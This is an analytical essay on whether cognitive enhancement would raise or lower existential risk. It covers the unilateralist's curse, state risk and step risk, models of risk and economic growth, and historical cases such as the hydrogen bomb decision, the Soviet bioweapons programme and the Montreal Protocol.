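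Increasing the number of people capable of reducing existential risks doesn't guarantee that more people will work on them. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt's essay on how enhancing human intelligence might backfire, estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145 and that almost none of them are doing anything about the risk from AI. Another reader objected that the estimate applied rich countries' average score to the whole world, and revised estimates ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million. Even on the lowest estimate, very few of the people who could help seem to be helping. The commenter concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, or seeing which problems matter and acting on them. tsvibt replied that he was still thinking this through, but guessed he would come to place a high value on both enhancing intelligence and finding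 ways to improve other traits.

### Harm without malice

Persson and Savulescu concentrated on wicked people, but Harris pointed out that fools can also do great damage. He quoted the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that "in a global village there will be global village idiots" and that one could be too many. Persson and Savulescu agreed that negligence is also a danger. Harris expects cognitive enhancement to reduce idiocy, and it may well do so, but people who are neither wicked nor foolish can also cause a disaster.

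Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how a group of sensible, well-meaning people can do something that most of them think is a mistake. Suppose twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide it would be too dangerous, but the twentieth judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, so it goes ahead and everybody lives with the result. Similarly, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a grazier, did so, reportedly thinking that a few "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

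Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one member of a group can act for everybody, because the decision then falls to whoever has the most favourable opinion of the act. If the act is in fact harmful, the person with the most favourable opinion is quite likely to be wrong. Suppose that *n* actors each have a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be safe, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that any one of them correctly holds back is 1 − *p*, and the chance that they all do is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

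1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If five actors each independently have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 41 per cent. If greater intelligence halves their error rate to 5 per cent but also doubles the number of people able to act to ten, the chance is 40 per cent, so almost all of the benefit is lost. With fifteen actors at 5 per cent, it is 54 per cent, and humanity is worse off although everyone's judgement has improved.

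In the paper's slightly more detailed model, each actor's estimate of the act's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the typical error is 1, each actor has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking that the act would do good. With four actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 per cent.

The number of extra actors created by a rise in intelligence depends on what stops people from acting now. If only people with scores above 145 can carry out the dangerous act, and nothing else holds them back, the 10-point rise would increase the number of actors from five to about 36. To keep the risk at 41 per cent, their error rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. A modest rise in intelligence seems unlikely to reduce errors that much. If the act requires a billion-dollar laboratory, the number of actors would hardly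 change, so the rise would improve judgement while adding almost no danger.

The formula also assumes that actors make mistakes independently, but scientists who have read the same papers are likely to make the same mistakes. If all fifteen actors always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a mistake would be 5 per cent, the same as for a single actor. Real groups are presumably somewhere between full independence and full agreement, so the formula probably overstates how much harm extra actors do.

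Very rational actors could avoid the curse without talking to one another. Bostrom and colleagues borrow the method from auctions, where a sensible bidder realises that the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth, and so bids less. Somebody thinking of releasing a new organism should likewise ask what it would mean if nobody else thought the release was wise. Under one set of assumptions, each of two actors should go ahead only if the estimated benefit is more than about half a typical error. With four actors, it should be at least as large as a typical error. This takes rationality more than intelligence, because the idea is simple once explained, but people have to accept that being the only one in favour is evidence that they are mistaken.

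Bostrom and colleagues show that the group could also remove its bias towards action by following a simple rule, such as leaving the decision to the tallest person able to act. They don't recommend this rule (a majority vote does better), but in their model it does nearly as well as the sophisticated calculation. Following it takes hardly any intelligence, but it works only if everyone follows it.

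The unilateralist's curse also applies when any member of a group can block something good. If a treaty needs every country's signature, one government that wrongly thinks it harmful can stop it, and the chance of such a mistake grows with the number of governments. Greater intelligence would reduce this danger if it improved each government's judgement, because it would not increase the number of governments.

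The past successes of people who acted alone offer some reassurance about leaks and unorthodox ideas, but no number of successes could make up for one mistake that caused human extinction. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm so far, perhaps because people were otherwise too deferential to authority.

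### Where the extra brainpower might go

In his second essay, which is mostly about AGI, tsvibt assumes that enhancement would be available to everyone. He lists reasons why extra intelligence might help dangerous AI research more than it helps safety research or regulation.

The list is partly his attempt to doubt his own project. He warns that he thinks many of the reasons, as he presents them, are untrue or misleadingly put, while others give him "some real pause". He doesn't say which are which, so the whole list can't be taken as his opinion.

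Most simply, enhanced people might go to work for AI companies, which offer money and status. They might do so even if they grew up hearing that AGI could kill everyone. tsvibt points out that many people already choose this work despite the warnings. Companies could deliberately recruit enhanced people, and might rush AI development for fear that such people would otherwise overtake or stop them. Extra intelligence might also speed up the search for fundamentally new kinds of AI, which depends mainly on hard thinking. Regulators would struggle to detect this research, because a few people could do it on ordinary computers, without the heavy electricity use that gives away a huge data centre.

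Research on making AI more capable may also be easier to divide up than alignment research. Thousands of people can run experiments at once, see what works, and combine one group's training method with another's design. tsvibt thinks alignment researchers can do much less of this, because the most important problems will show up only in an actual AGI. They often make progress by learning why a whole class of solutions can't work, and newcomers have to absorb those lessons before they can contribute. He compares this to P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Mathematicians have proved that several natural strategies for settling it must fail. This comparison is the only point he specifically questions, because he isn't sure that each of those proofs depended on the ones before it.

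If tsvibt is right, safety research needs a few extraordinary people more than a large number of people. But a general rise in intelligence increases the number of extraordinary people by the largest factor, as the table showed. That could offset some of the advantage AI companies get from having more useful work for everyone else.

tsvibt adds that alignment depends heavily on patience, humility and other traits that test scores don't capture well, so greater intelligence would help it less. This depends on how the traits combine. If only people with both a high score and great patience can do the work, and the two are unrelated, a 13-fold increase in high scorers still brings a 13-fold increase in people with both. But if half of the work consists of slow, patient checking that intelligence can't hurry, doubling the speed of the other half saves only a quarter of the time.

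Regulation may gain the least from greater intelligence. To get a law passed, people have to explain the danger to voters and officials, wait while they come to terms with it, and compete with other government business for attention. tsvibt thinks we already know how to do most of this and that it just takes a lot of work and time. Most of the people who need persuading are already alive and wouldn't receive much enhancement. If AI researchers get faster while regulators don't, the researchers might eventually escape control, as some people evade taxes. Conflict over enhancement could also distract governments or set them against each other.

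Even if greater intelligence sped up AI research and alignment equally, it might not help. Suppose people are 20 years from building AGI and 40 years from making it safe. Doubling the speed of both would bring AGI in 10 years and safety in 20, so safety would still come too late. An equal speedup can't change which comes first, though its effect on the total risk is a wider question.

tsvibt's last worry is that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains the strength of an adult. If the child gained an adult's self-control as well, there would be little to fear, but strength alone would be disastrous. One commenter thought this was the strongest argument against enhancement. The comparison is somewhat unfair to adults, who have more self-control than toddlers to begin with, and tsvibt himself expects intelligence to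 help with judgement. But he also observes that a trait is hard to increase if it is hard to measure. Parents choosing among embryos could select for the genes that predict IQ scores. As the commenter noted, there is no equivalent test for wisdom.

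## Would faster progress raise or lower the total risk?

Doubling the speed of both AI research and safety research wouldn't change which finished first. But it would halve the years humanity spent waiting for both, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen in any of those years. Greater intelligence would probably speed up most research at once, so we need to know whether it is safer to make the next century's progress quickly or slowly.

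### State risk and step risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, such as living with nuclear arsenals. In the same way, a soldier who looks over a parapet for an hour is likelier to be shot than one who looks for a minute. A step risk comes from passing through a transition once, however long the transition takes to arrive. Crossing a minefield is similar, because someone who runs treads on about as much ground as someone who walks. Bostrom thinks that creating a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, could be a step risk if it happened suddenly.

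Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity faces a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year for 100 years, then a transition with a step risk of 10 per cent, and is safe afterwards. The chance of surviving the 100 years is 0.999^100, or 90.5 per cent, so the state risk adds up to 9.5 per cent. The chance of also surviving the transition is 0.905 × 0.9, or 81.4 per cent, so the total risk is 18.6 per cent.

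| Invented example | State risk | Step risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed, 100 years | 9.5% | 10% | 18.6% |
| Double speed, 50 years, equally well prepared | 4.9% | 10% | 14.4% |
| Double speed, 50 years, less well prepared | 4.9% | 15% | 19.1% |

Doubling the speed removes about half of the state risk, but if haste raises the step risk to 15 per cent, humanity ends up slightly worse off. The break-even step risk is about 14.4 per cent. (This is the same as the total in the second row because halving the wait saves exactly as much state risk as it leaves.)

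The margin shrinks quickly if the state risk is lower. At 0.01 per cent a year, the break-even step risk would be only 10.4 per cent, so a little carelessness would cancel the gain.

Bostrom believes the present state risk is low. He thinks an existential catastrophe would be very unlikely if technology stayed as it is for a decade, and that ten more years of preparation might make later transitions considerably safer. Even if the state risk were 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay would add only about 1 percentage point. The delay would lower the total risk if it cut the step risk from 10 per cent to below 9.1 per cent.

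*Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, includes an objection by Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, but nobody has seen any sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so something must stop nearly all civilisations from getting that far. If that obstacle lies ahead of us, it probably isn't a runaway AI, because an AI that colonised space would be as visible as its makers. That leaves dangers that strike before superintelligence, which would make the present much riskier than Bostrom thinks. But the obstacle may be behind us, for instance if life hardly ever begins. An AI could also destroy its makers and then stay at home, as one commenter pointed out. The argument is a reason to be less sure that the state risk is low, but it provides little basis for estimating that risk.

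### Whether preparation would keep pace

If a device sped up everything, including wars, elections and ageing, nobody would notice a difference and the total risk would stay the same. Cognitive enhancement would affect the risk because it would speed up some things more than others. Its effect on step risks depends on whether it would speed up preparation as much as it brought the transition forward.

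Some preparation consists of thinking. If people reach a dangerous transition in half the time only because they think twice as fast, they will have done just as much thinking by then. Other preparation takes calendar time. Two rival governments might come to trust each other's inspectors after 20 years without a serious violation, and being smarter wouldn't let them gain 20 years of experience in ten.

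In the invented example, suppose the step risk would be 30 per cent with no preparation and 10 per cent after 100 years of preparation at ordinary speed. If half of that improvement comes from thinking and half from the passage of time, doubling the speed keeps all 10 percentage points from thinking but only 5 of the 10 from time. The step risk is then 15 per cent, as in the last row of the table, and the speed-up slightly raises the total risk. If three quarters of the improvement comes from thinking, the step risk is 12.5 per cent and the total risk falls to 16.8 per cent. The speed-up stops reducing the total risk once about 44 per cent of the improvement depends on calendar time.

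Bostrom gives an example of each kind. In one, a new weapon will someday give every war a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Humanity's best hope is to learn to avoid war before then, as the countries of the European Union did after centuries of fighting each other. If greater intelligence would barely speed up that learning, enhancement would only make the weapon arrive sooner. His other example is keeping a superintelligence under control. Like tsvibt, he thinks this depends mainly on foresight, which greater intelligence would improve.

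Bostrom tentatively concludes that cognitive enhancement is desirable for reducing the risk from superintelligence. Smarter people would be more likely to see the need for preparation, and they would also be the ones taking the final step to superintelligence. He extends the conclusion to other risks that call for foresight and abstract reasoning, but not to those that call for gradual adaptation or for building institutions over generations. His conclusion is therefore narrower than the claim that greater intelligence alone would lead humanity to handle existential risks better. It also depends on how much of the work of controlling AI is intellectual. If controlling AI also requires laws, inspections and trust between rival governments, then AI is partly a risk that calls for building institutions, and his conclusion doesn't cover that part.

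Bostrom also describes, without endorsing it, an argument that the best way to get more preparation is to start the dangerous research sooner. On this view, society won't prepare seriously until a large research effort is under way, and an effort that starts early has more work left to do, which leaves more time between the first alarm and the finished technology. This assumes that people will use the extra time to prepare, but they might just as easily get used to the research and stop worrying.

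### Why a richer society might buy more safety

These calculations simply assume that humanity is safe after the transition. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) try to explain why danger might fall as technology advances, using a mathematical model of whether faster technological progress makes humanity more or less likely to survive in the long run.

They begin with a world where the danger in any year depends only on how advanced technology is. If people are going to pass through every level of technology anyway, faster progress means less time at each level, so less danger accumulates in total, though it can look reckless at the time because riskier technologies arrive sooner. If progress stopped, the yearly danger would stay above zero forever and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. They argue that returning the world to its condition in 1924 wouldn't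 help much either, because people would largely have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

This argument works only if very advanced technology is eventually safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it could be, because rich people are willing to give up more for safety. Someone on a very low income may reasonably take a dangerous job to feed their children, but a millionaire gains little from a slightly larger income and has a comfortable life to lose. Similarly, a poor society adopts risky technologies as they arrive, while a much richer one gives up a growing share of what it could consume to be safe. Existential risk then rises and later falls, like pollution in countries that industrialise first and clean up afterwards. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve.

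In the version of the model that they simulate, the danger in a given year is

*k* × *A* × *x*²

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of potential consumption that people actually consume, and *k* is a constant. If technology doubles and people go on consuming everything they can, the danger doubles. If they keep their consumption at the old level and spend the difference on safety, *x* halves and the danger falls by half.

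Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the existential risk is now about 0.1 per cent a year and will start to fall in about 25 years. On these assumptions, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so the results aren't forecasts, but they suggest that the benefit of speed is modest. That benefit would disappear if the leap left people less prepared for a later transition and so raised its step risk from 10 to 11 per cent.

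The argument that faster progress lowers total risk depends partly on how effective safety spending is. A society must be able to reduce the danger by holding its consumption steady and spending all further growth on protection. Aschenbrenner warned in the original 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth adds a lot of danger and the returns to research diminish quickly.

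The value of extra consumption must also fall fast enough as people get richer. In the 2024 model, doubling someone's consumption must more than halve the value they get from a little more. Otherwise, the danger never falls fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a rate of decline from the economic literature that is well above this threshold.

The third assumption is that a single planner sets policy, weighing consumption against safety in the best possible way. Even a planner who cared little about the distant future would buy more safety as society grew richer, because people would have more to lose in their own lifetimes. If that is right, growth could lower the danger without any improvement in people's motives, as the strong claim requires. But this result depends on a government that acts for everyone, and much of the difficulty with existential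 risk is that no such government exists.

In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman raised the concern that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse their result, though they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting.

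They also describe a case in which acceleration is disastrous. Suppose that safety policies improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of technology. If technology advances slowly enough, the yearly danger shrinks so fast that humanity may survive for ever. If technology speeds up and the policies don't, the danger shrinks too slowly and the chance of surviving for ever drops to zero, from about 14 per cent under one choice of numbers that fits their equations. This case matters most for cognitive enhancement, which might speed up research without speeding up lawmaking. Their more hopeful results concern an acceleration that affects everything equally.

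Most of the model deals with state risk. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner add step risks, which come from developing new technologies, the effect of speed becomes ambiguous. If each experiment is equally dangerous whether people run it alone or alongside other experiments, speed doesn't change the total risk unless it changes how much people spend on safety. Running experiments together may be safer if one precaution can cover all of them. For example, testing wastewater for new diseases would cover several biology laboratories, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

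Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), took this as a case against slowing down, arguing that risk is "outrun", not eliminated by waiting. The paper does not go that far. In a passage the newsletter quotes, the paper says that faster growth increases step risk if running twice as many experiments at once more than doubles the danger. In that case, the safest speed is finite and could be lower than the present one.

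### What if the danger never falls?

Carl Sagan imagined civilisations that invent the means to destroy themselves and survive only if they learn to limit how they use them. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) describes the "time of perils hypothesis", the view that humanity is in such a period and that existential risk will stay high for several centuries, then drop to a low level if humanity survives. Sagan expected prudence to end the danger, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect wealth to end it. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is not well supported.

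He shows how much depends on it with a simple model. Suppose that every century of human existence is equally valuable and that the risk of extinction in each is *r*. The expected value of the future, measured in centuries like ours, is then

(1 − *r*) / *r*

If existential risk stays at 20 per cent per century, humanity's expected future is four centuries, compared with 999 if it stays at 0.1 per cent. If the risk is 20 per cent for two more centuries and 0.1 per cent after that, the expected future is about 641 centuries, nearly all of it because of the drop. So people who think the present risk is very high can expect a long future only if they also believe it will fall a long way.

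Thorstad argues against the view that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value, but his point also matters for speed. In the worked example, rushing helped because the state risk ended with the transition. If that risk continues at 0.1 per cent a year after the transition, moving at double speed doesn't reduce people's exposure to it over the first century, and their total risk for that century is 18.6 per cent at either speed. If haste also raises the step risk to 15 per cent, the total is 23.1 per cent.

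Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that when the danger is already high, humanity can have a long future only if the danger is temporary. If it isn't, they say, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so faster progress can't make one more likely. But faster progress could still bring the catastrophe sooner, and one in 10,000 years would be much better than one in 100. In their own model, growth can shorten the time humanity has left if extra consumption loses its value too slowly. Bostrom likewise says that if some future step were sure to be fatal, we should slow down so that more generations could live first.

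Thorstad also criticised the Kuznets curve argument because the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology rather than consumption, according to *Summary*, Riley Harris's (2023) short account of Thorstad's paper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that he was criticising an earlier draft and that their current model is robust to the objection. This seems fair, since technology raises the danger directly in the current version. But the model still assumes that money can buy enough protection. A commenter under Thorstad's forum post *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* noticed a similar assumption in Aschenbrenner's original model, where safety research had to reduce risk exponentially and quickly. Vaccines and arms inspections show that people can buy some safety, but nobody has shown that it stays affordable as technology advances.

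### Choosing what to invent first

If the effect of faster progress on total risk depends on whether protection keeps up with danger, people could try to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that increase existential risk, and speeding up those that protect against it.

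The order in which technologies arrive can affect the total risk, even if they all arrive eventually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that creating a superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk and advanced nanotechnology (machines built from individual molecules) carries a 10 per cent risk. Suppose also that a superintelligence could make nanotechnology safe, but nanotechnology could not make superintelligence safe. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both dangers and the total is 28 per cent. Bostrom therefore thinks there could be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it were the riskiest technology. But he also expects it to become safer to create with time, because people will have worked longer on controlling it. In the example, it would be better to let nanotechnology come first if waiting cut the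 risk from superintelligence to below 11 per cent.

Scientists often object that holding back a field is futile because somebody else will do the research anyway. Bostrom remarks that hardly anybody says this about an increase in funding, although the same reasoning would imply that the extra money is wasted. Even if every possible technology will be invented eventually, people can still influence when each one arrives, who develops it and what defences exist by then.

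Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is compatible with this. They say that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make pathogens easier to engineer may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research. The worked example also suggests that this approach could reduce risk substantially. At ordinary speed, cutting the step risk from 10 per cent to 5.4 per cent would lower the total risk as much as doubling the speed of progress did.

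It is often hard to advance a protective technology by itself. Bostrom gives the example of whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software. Some people might prefer it to other kinds of AI because the result would be more like a person. But long before anyone could copy a whole brain, researchers might learn enough about how brains work to build an AI that borrowed a few of their tricks and was harder to control than either a full emulation or an AI not modeled on the brain. Funding brain emulation to improve safety could therefore lead to the most dangerous of the three.

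Cognitive enhancement is difficult to classify for a similar reason. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from a university seminar, uses the principle of differential development to argue both for slowing enhancement down, because it is a possible route to superintelligence, and for speeding it up, because it would prepare people to control a superintelligence. We can't tell from the principle which effect is larger.

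A government could guide what enhanced people work on by reserving well-paid posts for them in vaccine research or arms inspection, and by declining to fund work on more dangerous pathogens. This would need officials who wanted to do it and could tell protective research from dangerous research before it was finished.

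## What does history show about able people and dangerous technologies?

Torres argues that cleverness and destructiveness have grown together since the first humans, who had bigger brains than their ancestors and made the first stone tools. Mass extinctions then seem to have occurred wherever their better-equipped descendants went. In the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose while humanity acquired the means to destroy itself.

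### Did rising intelligence bring the danger?

Psychologists call the rise in IQ scores the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from nearly 4 million people in 31 countries and found an average gain of 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013. That adds up to about two standard deviations, so a person with an average score in 2013 would have outscored nearly 98 per cent of people in 1909. *Seventy years, 1000 samples, and 300,000 SPM scores* (Wongupparaj et al., 2023) looked at a single test of abstract reasoning and found a slightly slower gain of 2.2 points a decade between 1948 and 2020.

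Scores have probably risen faster than the general ability to solve problems, since it is hard to believe that nearly everyone in 1909 was dull by modern standards. Pietschnig and Voracek found gains of 4.1 points a decade on reasoning puzzles that need almost no prior knowledge, but only 2.1 on questions that test knowledge. Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025), in *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, review evidence that people have gained least on the tests that best reflect general ability. They compare this to a decathlete who trains for one event and scores more points without becoming a better all-round athlete. Their own data showed no sign of such specialisation, but came from a small and unusual group of 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers. The tests have also changed, which limits what anyone can infer from the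 trend, according to *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis running to 2025.

Several of the studies that Oberleiter and colleagues review found score gains nearly twice as large among low scorers as among high scorers. The earlier calculation, in which a 10-point rise produced 13.5 times as many people with scores above 160, applies only if everyone gains equally. If the gains in the twentieth century were mostly among the lowest scorers, they added far fewer exceptional people than that, and we can't learn much from that history about how multiplying the number of such people would affect existential risk.

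The Flynn effect is very unlikely to have caused the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi, John von Neumann and Robert Oppenheimer, three of the people who did most to make the bomb possible, had all finished their studies by 1930, before most of the rise in IQ scores. They would have been exceptional in any generation. The bomb depended on a few people like them, a recent discovery in physics, and a wartime government willing to pay for it.

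### Warheads fell while scores rose

Nuclear arsenals grew along with test scores for four decades, then shrank. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which is regularly updated, estimates that the world's stock of warheads reached about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen by 83 per cent, to about 12,187, by the start of 2026. If greater intelligence drove the growth of destructive power, we might have expected arsenals to keep growing with test scores.

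IQ scores kept rising in many countries while the number of nuclear weapons fell. Flynn and Shayer (2017), in *IQ decline and Piaget*, report that Americans kept gaining about 3 points a decade until at least 2014. Nordic scores fell after 1995, at a rate that would amount to nearly 7 points over thirty years, but no Nordic country has nuclear weapons, so this decline can't explain the reduction in weapons.

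Governments made most of the cuts in nuclear warheads in the 1990s. At the usual rate, average IQ scores would have risen by about three points in that decade, far too little to explain the size or timing of the cuts. The Cold War had ended, and the two governments with nearly all the warheads no longer expected to fight each other.

A comparison between countries gives Torres no more support. In the studies Pietschnig and Voracek review, the countries with the strongest IQ gains were Austria, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands and Spain. Of these, only France and Israel have nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain, where gains were weaker, also have them. Germany and Japan could surely build a bomb, but they have promised not to and rely on American protection.

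Schooling and wealth also grew over the same century. Pietschnig and Voracek found that IQ scores tended to rise faster when income per person did, and a richer country can afford more missiles as well as more schools. Almost any two things that grew during the twentieth century will be correlated, whether or not one caused the other.

But an 83 per cent fall in warheads doesn't mean the danger has fallen as much. The remaining weapons could kill an enormous number of people, and Kristensen and colleagues warn against comparing today's totals with those of the 1950s, because modern forces are far more capable. Torres was also writing about humanity's *capacity* for destruction, and people who dismantle a bomb still know how to build one. So the number of warheads mostly reflects what governments choose to do with an ability they keep. Those choices changed enormously while intelligence changed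 very little, and they are now changing again. Military stockpiles have started to grow, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the long decline in the total is likely to reverse.

We learn little from averages and totals about how very able people decide what to do when they face a grave hazard, so it is more useful to look at particular cases.

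### The dispute over the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the weapons physicist Herbert York recalls that most American atomic scientists had expected a gap of four or five years. Most officials and members of Congress were still astonished, because they had forgotten the estimate or never heard it. Some of them wanted to respond by developing the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which might be 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs used in 1945.

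The government asked the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of leading scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee thought this had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight members present supported it. They objected to a bomb with no upper limit on its power, which in practice could only be used to kill civilians on a vast scale. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and the same report called for more atomic bombs suited to the battlefield.

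Six of the eight wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that if the Soviets used one, the existing American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. In a separate annex, Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

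On the other side, Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez argued that somebody was bound to build the hydrogen bomb, according to *Opposition to Development*, a short history on the Atomic Archive website. John von Neumann also favoured going ahead. Supporters feared that if only the Soviet Union had the bomb, the United States would become a second-class power or worse. They also denied that the bomb raised a new moral question. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that "all war is horrible".

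Fermi and von Neumann were among the ablest people of their century, and they took opposite sides. Neither seems to have made an error that a cleverer colleague could have pointed out. Their disagreement gives some reason to doubt that people a step or two smarter than von Neumann would reliably know when they were right.

The Atomic Energy Commission's advice to the president, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), suggests why. All five commissioners accepted the same technical premises. They agreed that the bomb would probably work and that the Soviets could probably build one in about the same time. They also agreed that exploding perhaps ten of them might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, and that the bomb might not add much to America's power to retaliate by 1956. But they split three to two against developing it.

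The two in the minority, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to try secret talks with Moscow and go ahead if these failed. Dean feared that renouncing the bomb would hand the Soviet Union a monopoly. Henry Smyth, a physicist in the majority, thought a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. He also doubted "the ability of even the wisest to predict future events". So the commissioners mainly disagreed about how a secretive government would react and which risks were worth running. Judging which risks were worth running called for wisdom. Better thinking might have helped a little in predicting the Soviet reaction, but the commissioners needed information about Stalin's intentions more.

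Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026), the team that gathered after this decision included Fermi. He had called the weapon evil months before. Calculations kept showing that Teller's favoured design would fail, until Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951. In November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device that exploded with the force of 10 million tons of TNT.

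The Soviet Union had started a high-priority programme at about the same time as the Americans, and tested a comparable design in 1955. The committee's majority had thought it far from certain that the Soviets would succeed within ten years. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov may well have been right, but nobody tested this by trying the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed. Truman could direct American laboratories, but no institution could bind both governments.

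### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign it, but then greatly enlarged its secret programme. Much of the growth took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officials presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

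Some scientists actively promoted the Soviet biological weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, helped to persuade the country's leaders that the military needed modern molecular biology. Soviet biology was still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had used Stalin's support to suppress genetics, and military money offered a way to rebuild it. The programme also gave researchers better equipment, better pay and a chance to do advanced work. Unlike the members of Aum Shinrikyo, presumably hardly any of them wanted a catastrophe.

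Many also thought they were defending their country. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but Soviet officials widely assumed that it continued in secret. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, said he believed this until he toured American sites in 1991 and found no programme. Intelligent people had speculated for years without correcting the mistake. An inspection system might have corrected it much sooner, but the convention did not provide for one.

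The people in charge had ample warning of the danger in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and the programme went on. The outside world learned the programme's true scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989, and from Alibek, who moved to the United States in 1992. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year and ordered an end to it. Foreign inspectors never gained access to the main military laboratories, so they couldn't confirm that all the work had stopped.

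Both cases involve armies and enemies, which may be why they went so badly. The other two began when scientists warned about products and experiments unrelated to war.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Nobody could see the damage, so at first the case for it rested almost entirely on chemical reasoning, the kind of work that intelligence helps with most.

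The companies that made CFCs stood to lose from a ban. DuPont, the largest, disputed the theory, though it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were harmful. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but progress then slowed, and DuPont cut back its search for substitutes. Britain later resisted the deep cuts that American negotiators wanted, although its prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had trained as a chemist and could have followed Molina and Rowland's argument better than almost any other head of government. Her government also had to consider the interests of a large CFC manufacturer.

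In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. No one had calculated that this would happen. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established the cause. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later to phase them out almost completely. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

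The protocol worked largely because it reduced what countries gained by staying out. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that refused to join would lose markets. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch. DuPont began supporting international limits in 1986 because it expected that it could sell substitutes and preferred rules for everyone to American rules that would burden it alone. The American government also estimated that fewer skin cancers would repay the cost of the cuts many times over, so it had good reason to act for its own citizens' sake alone.

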